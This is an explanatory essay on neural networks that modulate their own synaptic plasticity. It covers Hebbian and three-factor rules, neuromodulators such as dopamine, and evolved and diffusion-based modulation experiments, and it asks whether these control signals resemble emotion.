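# Neural networks that control their own plasticity, and whether their control signals resemble emotion

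## How a network can change its own connections

An artificial neural network is a mathematical model made of many simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, and in most networks those strengths stop changing once training ends. Other networks keep changing their connections while they run, and some of these also compute a signal that controls the timing, size and direction of the changes. The idea comes from neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that some neurons release and that alter how other neurons respond and learn. Neuromodulators also play a part in stress, fear and other emotional states, which is a reason to compare these control signals with emotion.

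### Units, weights and ordinary training

Each unit holds one number, its activity, and each connection between units has a strength, its weight, which can be negative. To compute its activity, a unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a function that keeps it within bounds. With incoming activities of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.4 and −0.2, the sum is 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3. A network's response to an input therefore depends mostly on its weights.

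Training sets them. In gradient descent, the standard method, a researcher picks a measure of error, and the training program works out for each weight how steeply the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. That slope is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. The program repeats this over many examples. The learning rate is part of the training procedure, not the network, and researchers often set a schedule for it in advance, for instance large at first and smaller later. A setting that follows a schedule from outside the network is a scheduled hyperparameter.

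Engineers usually freeze a network's weights after training, so the network "in effect stops learning at the moment training ends" (Miconi, Stanley and Clune, 2018, *Differentiable Plasticity*). A frozen network can still store information about recent events in the activity of its units if some of its connections loop back. But a network has far more connections than units, which is one reason to suspect that it could store more if its connections could change too.

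### The Hebbian rule

The best-known recipe for changing a connection without any measure of error goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that joint activity strengthens the link between two neurons. In its simplest form the rule is

change in weight = η × x × y

where x is the activity of the sending unit, y the activity of the receiving unit and η (eta) a small learning rate. Take a weight of 0.5, a sending activity of 1 and η = 0.1. If the receiving unit simply passes on its weighted input, its activity is 0.5, and the weight grows by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, to 0.55. Had either unit been silent, the weight would have stayed at 0.5.

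When the same input arrives again, the larger weight makes the receiving unit respond more strongly (0.55), so the next increase is also larger (0.055). Each repetition multiplies the weight by 1.1, and after fifty repetitions it is about 59. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this loop to the shriek of a microphone and a loudspeaker feeding each other.

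A hard ceiling on the weight will stop this, as will a decay term that grows faster than the Hebbian term. Oja's rule uses such a decay term. The change is η × (x × y − w × y²), where w is the current weight. At w = 0.5, the weight grows by 0.0375, instead of 0.05 without the decay. At w = 1 the two terms cancel, and at w = 1.2 the weight falls by about 0.05, so it settles at 1. The decay has to respond quickly, though. When Zenke and Gerstner made it depend on a slow running average of the receiving unit's activity, the system began to oscillate, and a slow enough average can cause runaway growth. They estimate that in a realistic network, the stabilizing mechanism must act within seconds to minutes. The best-known biological process that rescales synapses (the connections between neurons) takes hours or days, so they argue that brains must also have a faster mechanism.

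The Hebbian rule also has no term for whether a change was useful, and adding a ceiling or a decay term doesn't fix this. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) gives the example of an animal that turns left at the junction of a T-shaped maze. The neurons that represent the junction and those that represent turning left are active together, so the rule strengthens the link between them whether or not there is food down the left arm. The missing term also causes a problem for memory, because if every joint activation alters a connection, new patterns, including ones that nobody needed to store, soon overwrite old ones.

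### A third factor

The three-factor rule multiplies the Hebbian change by one more number, the modulatory signal M:

change in weight = M × η × x × y

With the same figures as before, M = 1 gives the plain Hebbian result, and the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.55. With M = 0.2 it rises by only 0.01. With M = 0 it stays at 0.5, although the two units were just as active, and with M = −1 it drops by 0.05 to 0.45. As Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues point out in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018), the third factor controls both the speed of learning, through its size, and the direction, through its sign.

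A negative M reverses whatever change the Hebbian term would have made, and that change is not always a strengthening. Where units can have negative activity, x × y can be negative, and a negative M then raises the weight. A negative signal also does not exactly undo an earlier positive one. If M = 1 has taken the weight to 0.55 and M = −1 follows on the same input, the weight falls by 0.055 to 0.495. The third factor does not prevent runaway growth either. If M stays at 1, the rule is again the plain Hebbian one, so a network still needs its ceiling or its decay.

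A single value of M can be sent to every connection and still produce selective changes. Frémaux and Gerstner give the example of a network that has learned to recognize apples and is shown a banana for the first time. Its failure to recognize the banana triggers a novelty signal that reaches both the "apple" and the "banana" connections. Only the "banana" connections change, because only they join units that were both active.

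### When the signal comes late

Rewards tend to arrive after the activity that led to them, when x and y have already changed. Models therefore give each connection an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent joint activity, alongside its weight. Joint activity raises the trace without changing the weight. When a modulatory signal arrives, the weight changes by the signal times the remaining trace. Suppose the joint activity in the example leaves a trace of 0.05 that halves every second. A signal of M = 1 two seconds later then adds 0.0125 to the weight. If no signal comes, the trace fades and the weight stays the same.

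Theorists predicted that traces for simple actions should last roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds, well before anyone had measured one. Gerstner and colleagues explain this range with the example of a baby who grabs at a bottle three times and succeeds on the third attempt. If traces faded in much less than a second, none would remain to be reinforced when the milk arrived. If they lasted much longer, the two failed grabs would get nearly as much credit as the successful one.

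Later measurements fitted the theory in one brain region and varied in others. In a 2014 experiment that Gerstner and colleagues review, Yagishita and colleagues activated synapses in the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that helps to select actions, and triggered dopamine release at various delays. Dopamine still strengthened the synapses when it came one second after the activity, but had no effect four seconds after or two seconds before. In the cortex, He and colleagues (2015) found that noradrenaline could convert a trace into strengthening up to five seconds later, while serotonin converted a different, shorter trace into weakening. The cortex seems to use two chemicals to do what the formula does with one signed number.

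Some learning has to span far longer gaps. An animal that falls ill well after eating something new will avoid that food in future. In *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) found that certain neurons release acetylcholine, another neuromodulator, into the amygdala during both the novel meal and the later illness. They also found that acetylcholine makes neurons there more responsive for long enough to help connect the meal with the illness.

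### Two loops of learning

In most of the systems covered here, the plasticity rule comes from a second, slower learning process, which determines which connections are plastic, how plastic they are, and what drives M. This slower process, called the outer loop, is training or evolution across many episodes. It shapes the inner loop, which is learning by plasticity within one episode or lifetime.

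In a maze task from Miconi and colleagues, an agent has to find a reward, remember where it is and return to it each time the program moves the agent to a random spot. Every connection in the agent's network has a fixed weight, which stays constant during the episode, and a plastic weight, which a Hebbian rule updates as the agent moves around. A trained number, the plasticity coefficient, scales the effect of the plastic weight. In the first episode the agent wanders more or less at random. After 300,000 episodes of gradient descent on the fixed weights and the coefficients, it memorises the reward's location and heads back there. The network stores the location in its plastic weights, an ability it acquired through gradient descent.

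Evolution can also serve as the outer process, as it presumably did for animals. A program makes random variants of a network, lets each one learn during its lifetime, and breeds the next generation from those that did best. *Born to Learn* (2017), a review of such work, cites experiments in which learning evolved faster when the networks could include neuromodulation.

The signal M is self-generated only in a limited sense. A network may compute M at every step from only its own activity and inputs, but the whole mechanism for computing it can still come from an outer loop that a researcher designed. Evolution similarly produced the mechanisms in an animal's brain, so this does not by itself count against the comparison with brains.

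### What dopamine and acetylcholine do

Neurons that release dopamine fire in short bursts when a reward is better than expected, which is close to what a three-factor rule needs as its M. Dopamine can also reverse the direction of a change in synaptic strength. *Dopamine increases protein synthesis in hippocampal neurons enabling dopamine-dependent LTP* reports that in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, a pattern of paired activity cut synaptic strength to 64% of its starting level on its own but raised it to 138% when dopamine followed. Dopamine without the pairing left synapses at 102%, in effect unchanged. Multiplying joint activity by M predicts this lack of change, since there was no joint activity. It does not predict the weakening caused by pairing alone, because the simple formula gives no change when no dopamine is added.

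In the striatum, dopamine's effect on connections also depends on acetylcholine. A sparse population of neurons there releases acetylcholine fairly steadily and pauses when a reward or a cue for one appears. Reynolds, Avvisati and colleagues (2022), in *Coincidence of cholinergic pauses, dopaminergic activation and depolarisation of spiny projection neurons*, controlled the timing of these signals in anaesthetised rats. When a dopamine burst coincided with a pause and electrical excitation of the receiving cell, the cell's response to its input grew by 17.2% on average. The response barely changed (−1.0%) when dopamine and excitation coincided with the acetylcholine neurons' active phase instead, and it fell by 14.0% when dopamine arrived during the pause without excitation of the receiving cell. Each group had only five to seven animals, so the difference between groups is better established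 than the exact size of the increase.

Recordings from awake animals suggest the same thing. Neuroscience News' *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine’s Role* describes a 2026 experiment in which Jang and colleagues measured dopamine and acetylcholine while rats worked for water. Dopamine predicted the rats' later behaviour, a sign of learning, when it came just after a dip in acetylcholine but not when it came before the dip. When it coincided with a burst of acetylcholine, it predicted how vigorously the rat was about to move. The timing often differed by tens of milliseconds between these cases.

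It is less clear what the dips in acetylcholine signal. Zhang, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning*, trained rats to respond to one odour and ignore another. Dips appeared after about 20 trials, equally for both odours, while dopamine began to differ between the odours only after about 54. They conclude that dopamine determines what an animal learns, and that acetylcholine determines how fast it learns by marking which cues matter. Bouabid, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct spatially organized striatum-wide acetylcholine dynamics for the learning and extinction*, studied a different part of the striatum in mice. They found dips for outcomes better than expected and rises for worse ones, which looks more like a signed prediction error than a control on learning speed. Both accounts could be right for the regions they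 studied.

### Three questions for every case

With this much variety in brains, "a modulatory signal" on its own says rather little about a system. Three things need separate answers.

M occupies the same place in the formula as the learning rate, so the two could be combined into a single number. The formula alone therefore doesn't distinguish a modulatory signal from a learning-rate schedule, except that a learning rate is not normally negative. The difference is where the value comes from, which can be a timetable, a reward from the environment, or the network's own activity and inputs. *NeuroPlastic* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one in-between case. It scales each step of gradient descent by a factor that responds to how training is going, but the training program computes that factor from gradients, and the factor has no role once training stops.

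Theorists usually treat the signal M as a broadcast to all connections at once, so they write it without an index for any particular neuron. In brains, the signal's reach is less uniform. In *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026) traced 132 single neurons from the small cluster that supplies noradrenaline to most of the mouse brain. The cluster as a whole reaches nearly everywhere, but most of its neurons serve mainly one region or a few. Those that project to the cortex were active when outcomes differed from expectation. An artificial signal may likewise cover the whole network, one layer or a single unit.

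The control signal may act on plasticity alone, so that behaviour changes only later, through the altered weights. It may also act directly on the activity of units, as dopamine does when it makes a movement more vigorous. In *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) stress that biological neuromodulators work on several scales, from the single synapse to the whole network, and that one task usually involves several of them.

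An animal's emotional state is positive or negative, and it changes perception, memory, learning and action together. If a network computes a number that starts, stops or reverses its own learning, is that number more like an emotional state than a learning-rate schedule set from outside is?

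## Evolved networks with modulatory neurons

A network can compute its own modulatory signal using neurons dedicated to that task. In *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008) used simulated evolution to build small networks from standard and modulatory neurons, then compared them with networks in which the modulatory neurons had no effect. Modulation made a large difference on a hard maze but very little on an easy one.

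### Two kinds of neuron

A standard neuron works like the units described earlier. A modulatory neuron responds to its own inputs in the same way, but its output has no effect on the activity of the neurons it reaches. It adds to a second total in each of them, the modulatory input m, which scales the plasticity of that neuron's incoming connections:

change in weight = tanh(m/2) × η × (A × x × y + B × x + C × y + D)

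Here x, y and η mean the same as before, and tanh(m/2), which always lies between −1 and 1, replaces M. At m = 1, tanh(m/2) is 0.46.

In the bracket, the A term is Hebbian, the B term depends only on the sending neuron's activity, the C term depends only on the receiving neuron's activity, and the D term changes the weight regardless of either neuron's activity. With A = 1 and the other coefficients at 0, this is the three-factor rule. Evolution sets a single value of η and of each coefficient for the whole network. It also sets the starting weights and the number and wiring of the neurons.

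Each neuron has its own m, so one part of a network can learn while another stays as it is. The modulatory signal affects only plasticity, and the wiring determines how far it reaches, whereas in some other models the signal spreads through space like a chemical. A more recent evolved network, in *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (2026), instead uses four numbers named after dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine to change how strongly neurons respond, without changing the weights. The researchers set those numbers by hand.

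### Foraging for nectar

Soltoggio, Dürr and colleagues (2007) first tested an early version of this model on a foraging task, described in *Evolving Neuromodulatory Topologies for Reinforcement Learning-like Problems*. A simulated bee makes 300 flights over a field of blue and yellow flowers. One colour yields more nectar on average, and the better colour changes from time to time. The network receives the proportions of blue, yellow and grey in the bee's view, a signal at landing and the amount of nectar found. Its output sets the probability that the bee changes direction.

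In the hardest part of the bee's life, flowers of either colour are empty a quarter of the time, and otherwise one colour holds twice as much nectar as the other, so a single empty flower is weak evidence of which colour is better. One evolved bee stayed with the better colour after an occasional empty flower, left it after three in a row, and then immediately returned.

A learning strategy evolved in 45 of 50 runs with modulatory neurons but in only 2 of 40 without them, and those two networks handled only the simpler reward schemes. The successful modulated networks were small, with about one modulatory and one standard neuron each. In one that performed well, the modulatory signal stayed low during flight, jumped to its maximum at landing, and fell to zero when the bee saw the grey ground outside the field, where there was never any nectar. This made plasticity strongest when the reward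 arrived and switched it off where there was nothing to learn.

Despite that result, the task doesn't need modulation. In *Neural Plasticity and Minimal Topologies for Reward-based Learning* (2008), Soltoggio evolved networks with ordinary plasticity and no modulatory neurons, and they solved the same foraging problem, including a reward scheme that the 2007 bees had met only in testing. The best of them had a single neuron. That neuron received reward as an ordinary input, so reward changed its activity at landing, while the flower's colour was still in view. The Hebbian term could then link the colour to the reward. In this task, reward can therefore guide learning through the neuron's own activity, y, without a third factor.

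The two studies used different genetic encodings and evolutionary settings. The 2007 result therefore shows that modulatory neurons helped one search procedure find a solution, not that a bee needs them to learn.

### Single and double mazes

In the maze experiments, an agent leaves home, follows a corridor to a junction, turns left or right, collects the reward at the end and has to return home. One end holds a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.2, and the large reward moves after about 50 trips. The double maze has a second junction on each side, making four ends, so the agent has to remember two turns out and two turns back. A life lasts 100 trips in the single maze and 200 in the double maze.

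The network's inputs show only whether the agent is at a junction, at a maze end or at home, and how much reward it has just collected. A single output number stands for left, straight on or right. The inputs are deliberately sparse so that the agent can't store the answer in its position. In preliminary experiments that Soltoggio mentions in a doctoral thesis, robots in physical-style mazes seemed to remember a light on one side of the corridor, but they had actually moved to that wall and followed it round the corner.

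For the double maze, a population of 1,000 networks evolved for 1,000 generations. The program divided the population into groups of five, copied the best network in each group over the other four, and mutated the results, sometimes adding, duplicating or deleting a neuron. Soltoggio and colleagues did 50 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, modulation was fixed at 0, so the weights never changed. In the second, it was fixed at 1, so every connection was always plastic. In the third, modulatory neurons could set the modulation.

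Plastic networks did far better than fixed ones. Modulation added only a small advantage in the single maze but a large one in the double maze. According to Soltoggio's 2008 thesis, *Evolutionary and Computational Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity*, an agent that wanders the double maze at random without crashing collects about 80 points in a life. Even a perfect agent loses a little each time it has to search for the large reward, so it collects 195.2. The thesis sets the threshold for a solution at 180 points, which 47 of the 50 runs with modulatory neurons reached, compared with 4 of the 50 with constant plasticity.

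Those four show that constant plasticity can solve the task, so the advantage of modulatory neurons lies at least partly in how easily evolution finds a solution. The comparison also has a confound. In the constantly plastic networks, every connection follows the same rule all the time. Modulatory neurons can change when a connection learns, but they can also keep some connections fixed while others change. A fairer comparison would have given each connection in the constantly plastic networks its own plasticity coefficient, which might have closed some of the gap.

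Other evidence also suggests that the modulatory neurons were useful. After the first 1,000 generations, the experimenters stopped adding neurons but kept deleting them. Modulatory neurons disappeared completely when they had no effect on plasticity, but about two per network survived when they did affect it.

### What the evolved signals did

When the experimenters disabled modulation in successful networks, the agents still went straight along corridors and turned at junctions without crashing more often. But most could turn in only one direction, and none could learn where the large reward was. These networks did worse than those that had evolved without modulation, presumably because their whole design depended on it.

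In the thesis, Soltoggio remarks that this loss of reward-seeking resembles anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure in rewards. The comparison is loose because the test can't separate a loss of motivation from a loss of learning. An agent that can't learn where the reward is will fail to seek it out, however strongly the reward motivates it.

The inability to turn both ways suggests a more mundane role for the signal. Many of the modulated networks had a direct connection from the junction input to the output, and the agent turned left if the connection's weight was negative and right if it was positive. Modulated plasticity changed that weight between junctions, so the network had stored the next turn before the agent arrived. The constantly plastic networks always had an extra neuron in between. They took an average of 2.21 computing steps to produce a turn, compared with 1.43 for the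 modulated ones. When Soltoggio allowed only one step at each junction, constant plasticity produced no optimal solution in 50 runs, while the modulated networks did almost as well as before.

The signal therefore helped steer the agents. It changed weights both when the reward moved and within a single trip, where the changes served as a short-term memory for the route. Another experiment fits this interpretation. Soltoggio gave the agents four extra inputs that showed which end held the large reward, so they no longer had to discover it. Evolution was still considerably faster with modulatory neurons.

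The signals also responded to reward. In one network from a double maze without the return trip, modulation was normally zero, rose at junctions, stayed at zero when the agent collected a large reward, and turned negative when it collected a small one. A modulatory neuron in another network, which had solved the maze with the return trip, showed much the same pattern with the signs reversed. Soltoggio calls this a surprise signal and compares it with the prediction errors of dopamine neurons.

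I'd be slow to read that much into two networks, and the pattern has a simpler explanation.

A true prediction error depends on what the agent expected, but with only two sizes of reward, a neuron that turns negative whenever the reward is small would look the same. Because the coefficients and η can be positive or negative, a negative signal in one network can have the same effect on the weights as a positive signal in another. The sign helps determine which way the weights move, but doesn't by itself indicate whether things are going well or badly for the agent.

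Learning did not have to be Hebbian either. In one network that solved the double maze, A, B and D had evolved to zero, so weight changes depended only on the receiving neuron's activity and the modulatory signal. In another experiment, Soltoggio allowed only the D term, so weights changed with the modulatory signal alone. Evolution still found an optimal solution to a version of the double maze without the return trip in 27 of 30 runs.

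### Reward as the modulatory signal

The maze networks received reward as an ordinary input, and their modulatory neurons combined it with the other inputs to produce a signal. That signal could rise even at a junction, where there was no reward. In Miconi (2023), *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, the modulatory signal is the reward itself. The program supplies it from outside, and evolution shapes the network that receives it.

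The experiment has three nested loops:

- In a trial, which lasts one simulated second, the network sees two stimuli in turn, each either 0 or 1, and has to answer 0 or 1. It holds the first stimulus in the activity of its neurons until the second arrives.
- A life consists of 400 trials of one task. The plastic weights start at zero and carry over from trial to trial, so this is where the network learns the task.
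- Evolution runs for 1,000 generations of 500 individuals each, and adjusts the fixed weights and the plasticity coefficients.

There are four possible pairs of stimuli and so 16 possible tasks, one for each way of assigning answers to the pairs. Miconi withheld the matching task, in which the network must report whether the two stimuli were the same. It is the hardest task because neither stimulus alone gives any clue to the answer. Miconi also withheld the version with every answer reversed, which left 14 tasks for training.

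The network has 70 neurons, all connected to one another. Its learning rule relies on small random disturbances to their activity. Each connection keeps an eligibility trace, which records the disturbance to the receiving neuron multiplied by the activity of the sending neuron. After the network answers, the program multiplies every trace by the same reward R and by a learning rate of 0.03, then adds the result to that connection's plastic weight. R is minus the error, so it is never positive.

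A network can learn from a signal that only punishes, because larger errors change the weight more. Suppose an upward disturbance leaves a trace of 1 and leads to an error of 0.2, while on another trial a downward one leaves a trace of −1 and leads to an error of 0.6. The first changes the weight by −0.006 and the second by +0.018, for a net change of +0.012 in the direction that produced the smaller error. If the errors were equal, the two changes would cancel.

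This rule is not enough by itself. Before evolution, with random fixed weights and every plasticity coefficient at 0.5, the networks performed poorly and learned little over 400 trials. After 1,000 generations, they could learn the matching task within one lifetime from stimuli and rewards, although no ancestor had trained on it. In a typical run, the coefficients ended up between 0 and 1.83, with a median of 0.47, slightly below the starting value, so evolution had not simply made the networks more plastic.

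Miconi also removed parts of the system and found that the networks needed both plasticity and an outer loop (here, evolution) to shape it. Without plasticity, they failed on both the training tasks and an easier withheld task, even with twice as many neurons. With plasticity only among ten neurons, they still learned, though less well. When one very long life of 1,000 successive tasks replaced evolution, performance on the matching task stayed at chance.

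The matching task was new to the networks only in a narrow sense, because it had the same format as the 14 training tasks and came from the same small family. Miconi acknowledges that tasks this simple are arguably closer to "learning to memorize" than to learning to learn.

For the comparison with emotion, the more important limit is that R comes from outside the network. R reaches every plastic connection at once, as a broadcast neuromodulator might. The network also receives the error as a stimulus, but can use it to change R only by improving its next answer. Miconi suggests making R an output of the network, as Backpropamine, a 2019 system trained by gradient descent, had already done.

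### Why evolution, and why the networks were small

Miconi used evolution because each life lasts 20,000 time steps (400 trials of 50 steps), and gradient descent would have to trace the effect of every weight back through all of them. Evolution requires only a score at the end. After each generation, the program moves the network towards the mutations that led to lower error. The maze experiments had a further reason to use evolution, since they changed the number of neurons, which has no gradient because it can only change in whole steps.

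A drawback of evolution is that each individual's whole lifetime yields only one score. Miconi's population of 500 uses 10 million time steps per generation, or 10 billion over 1,000 generations, to tune a network with fewer than 10,000 fixed weights and plasticity coefficients. Miconi describes the experiments as strongly limited by computing resources. Soltoggio's maze networks were smaller still, with a cap of 16 neurons, and the modulated networks that solved the double maze had 3.7 neurons on average.

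Evolution can now be used on larger networks than these. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, and needed a population of only 30. Earlier work of this kind had stopped at a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) made the method about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with large populations, and trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576. Neither group evolved networks that change their own connections while they run. Evolving those would still require running each candidate long enough to test whether it can learn.

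## Diffusion-based neuromodulation and forgetting

In the maze networks, a modulatory neuron affected only the neurons it connected to. Many of the brain's neuromodulators reach further because neurons release them into the fluid between cells, where they spread. Neuroscientists call this volume transmission. In *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, Velez and Clune (2017) added a simulated version of it to small evolved networks to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network learns something new. The forgetting stopped, largely because the researchers had given each of two tasks its own part of the network to learn in.

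Networks forget because they tend to spread what they learn over many connections, so learning a second task changes weights that the first task depends on. One possible remedy is to keep the tasks in separate parts of the network and let only one part learn at a time.

### The two-season task

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, devised a task to test this remedy. A simulated animal meets several foods each day, half of them nutritious and half poisonous, and has to learn which to eat. Each year has five days of summer followed by five of winter, and a life lasts three years. Each season has its own associations, which stay the same throughout a life, so an animal that remembers summer through the winter makes no mistakes when summer returns. Every life has new associations, so evolution cannot build the answers in. A perfect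 animal scores 1, and one that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5.

The networks had modulatory neurons of the kind Soltoggio used. Some also evolved under a penalty for each connection, which favours sparse networks with modules, or loosely linked clusters. The median score was 0.94 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. When Ellefsen and colleagues ruled out modulatory neurons, the scores fell to 0.72 with the penalty and 0.70 without it, so the penalty barely helped networks that couldn't control when and where they learned.

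A further test linked the gap between 0.94 and 0.78 to forgetting. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved both groups again, this time resetting the modulated weights to random values at every change of season so that no network could carry what it learned into the next season. Both groups now scored 0.91. The networks with the penalty had dropped from 0.94, while the others had improved from 0.78, presumably because what they learned in one season had been interfering with the next.

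Velez and Clune point out, however, that no network had one module for summer and another for winter. In 31% of runs with the penalty, the inputs for reward and punishment were in a different module from the food inputs. The penalty also cut the number of connections by more than half, and Ellefsen and colleagues could not rule out that having fewer connections itself reduced the forgetting.

### Two sources in a flat network

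Velez and Clune changed the task to make separate modules easier to find. Each food is a string of three values, each 1 or −1, and the same eight foods appear in both seasons. In each season, one position in the string, the decision bit, shows whether a food is nutritious. For instance, the nutritious foods might be those with −1 in the first position in summer and those with 1 in the second position in winter. The network has one output for each season, and the program reads only the output for the current season.

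The network has 33 units in five layers (5, 12, 8, 6 and 2), and each unit has a position on a flat plane. Three of the five inputs receive the food. The other two receive feedback, one in summer and the other in winter. The feedback is 1 after a nutritious meal, −1 after a poisonous one, and 0 if the agent did not eat.

Two point sources sit at the left and right of the network, six units of distance apart. The left source always takes the value of the summer feedback, and the right source takes the value of the winter feedback. When a source is active, its simulated chemical instantly fills a circle of radius 1.5 and weakens with distance from the centre. The learning rule in Velez and Clune's methods section is the three-factor rule, with η set to 0.002 and a separate signal m for each receiving unit.

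With the paper's constants filled in, the signal for a unit at distance d from an active source is

m = tanh(16 × F × g), where g = 0.108 × e^(−2d²) up to d = 1.5, and 0 beyond it

and F is the feedback, 1 or −1. After a nutritious meal, m is about 0.94 at the source, 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.23 at 1 and 0.02 at the edge of the circle. After a poisonous meal it has the same size and the opposite sign.

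A simplified case shows how this teaches the agent the right choice. A direct connection runs from one food input to an output close to the source, in a season when foods with a 1 at that input are nutritious. If the agent eats a nutritious food, the input, the output and m are all positive, so the weight rises. If it eats a poisonous food, the input and m are negative and the output is positive, so the weight rises again. At the other two inputs, 1 and −1 are equally common among nutritious and poisonous foods, so the weight changes cancel over a day in which the agent tries every food, and the decision bit ends up controlling the output.

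A weight can move by at most about 0.075 over a season of 40 foods. But the units respond so steeply to their inputs that even this small shift can switch an output if evolution has left the starting weights close to balance.

### What the networks remembered

Velez and Clune compared networks that had either diffusion or ordinary modulatory neurons, and evolved each kind with and without a penalty for connections. They ran each of these four treatments 50 times, for 20,000 generations per run, then tested the best network from every run in 80 new lives. At the end of each season they switched learning off and counted one perfect association if the network would choose every food correctly in both seasons. A network normally can't do this at the end of its first summer, because it hasn't yet experienced a winter, so the maximum is five per life, or 400 across the 80 lives.

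The median was 395 with diffusion alone and 381 with diffusion and a connection cost. Both treatments with ordinary modulatory neurons had a median of 84.

Even those 84 required no memory of the earlier season. Winter has the same decision bit as summer one time in three, and in half of those cases the same value marks the nutritious foods, so the two seasons are identical in about one life in six. They were identical in 14 of these 80 lives. In such a life, a network that has learned one season also has the right answers for the other, so it can count as perfect at the end of all six seasons, and 14 lives times six seasons gives 84.

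That figure also suggests how these networks worked. For the first summer to count, the winter output must have given the right answers before the first winter began. Learning in summer must therefore have changed the winter output too, which is harmful unless the two seasons are identical.

Velez and Clune also measured how much of its knowledge a network retained from one season to the next. The median was 91.8% with diffusion and 29.6% without. A network that learns very little can still retain a high percentage of it, so they tested the networks again at the end of life with learning switched off. The diffusion networks had a median fitness of 1. The others had 0.75, the average of a perfect score in one season and the 0.5 baseline in the other. They still knew winter, the last season they had been through.

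### Why the forgetting stopped

To find out which connections served which season, the researchers worked backwards from each output. At every unit, they tried removing each possible combination of incoming connections and kept the smallest set that preserved the unit's activity closely enough. In the best networks, this usually left two separate paths, each running from a season's decision bit to its output. If both seasons used the same decision bit, the paths sometimes shared their first connections before splitting. In the worst networks, the paths were linked to each other or never connected the decision bit to the output.

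In diffusion networks, the weight changes were also divided by season. The connections that would form the summer path changed in summer, and those that would form the winter path changed in winter. In the other networks, a single season changed connections in both paths, or connections that the two seasons shared. Removing one connection from a summer path harmed performance only in summer, which confirms that the method had identified the paths correctly.

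A few networks with ordinary modulatory neurons also developed clearly separate paths, and they too forgot less. This suggests that separating the paths protects memory, and that diffusion is one way to separate them.

The learning rule makes the scores less surprising. In winter the summer source is at 0 and the winter chemical doesn't reach the summer side, so m is 0 there and the weights cannot change until summer returns. Evolution still had to supply connections and starting weights that let any of the three food inputs gain control of either output through the correct patch.

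Velez and Clune suggest that evolution rarely finds this arrangement with ordinary modulatory neurons because it needs a separate mutation for each modulatory connection, whereas a diffusing chemical reaches a whole group of units at once. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Modulatory neurons that relayed the summer feedback through connections of the right strengths would give every unit exactly the same m as the summer source does. The diffusion networks started with the equivalent of those connections, while the other networks had to evolve them. Testing networks with ready-made modulatory connections as well would have shown how much of the benefit came from the layout. Velez and Clune acknowledge that they designed the sources to encourage the modular solution they expected.

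### Where the signal came from

By the definition used here, this modulatory signal is not self-generated. The researchers chose the number of sources, their positions and the value each would carry, which is feedback from the environment. The program also switches from one source to the other when the season changes, so the network never has to detect the change. The network influences the signal only through its behaviour, since an uneaten food leaves the source at 0. Miconi's reward signal was external in much the same way, although it reached every plastic connection and this one reaches only a patch.

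The signal's sign has a clearer meaning here than in the maze networks, where it could have been an accident of the evolved coefficients. The signal is always positive after a good meal and negative after a bad one. But that meaning is programmed in, so it is little evidence of whether a network would develop a signal with valence (a positive or negative character) on its own.

In preliminary experiments, Velez and Clune tried to let evolution decide where to place the diffusing modulatory units and which inputs to give them. Evolution had trouble with both. Some units received irrelevant connections, so learning was no longer specific to one season. Others ended up so close together that learning was no longer confined to separate regions. The published experiment therefore shows that a well-placed regional signal can prevent forgetting in a very small network, but not whether a network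 can come to place one itself.

### GasNets: evolved sources that change activity

Husbands, Smith and colleagues had already let evolution place diffusing sources in 1998, though for another purpose. *Better Living Through Chemistry* introduced their GasNets, networks inspired by nitric oxide, a gas that passes easily through cell membranes in the brain. Evolution sets each unit's position on a plane and whether it can emit one of two simulated gases. It also sets what triggers the emission (the unit's own activity or a nearby gas), how far the gas reaches and how quickly it builds up and fades.

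The gas leaves the weights alone, and these stay at 1 or −1. It changes k in the formula for a unit's activity:

activity = tanh(k × total input + b)

where b is a constant that evolution sets for each unit. With a total input of 0.5 and b = 0, a unit's activity is 0.46 at k = 1, 0.96 at k = 4 and −0.46 at k = −1. One gas raises k and the other lowers it, so a gas can make nearby units more sensitive, less sensitive or reverse their response.

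Husbands and colleagues evolved GasNets to steer a robot towards a white triangle and away from a rectangle under flickering lights. They tried two ways of encoding the connections, with ten runs of each, and repeated the runs with the gas's effects switched off. With one encoding, evolving a reliable controller took an average of 1,305 generations with gas and 3,305 without. With the other, the averages were 970 and 5,340. The true gap for this second encoding is wider, because the researchers stopped four of the runs without gas at 10,000 generations without success.

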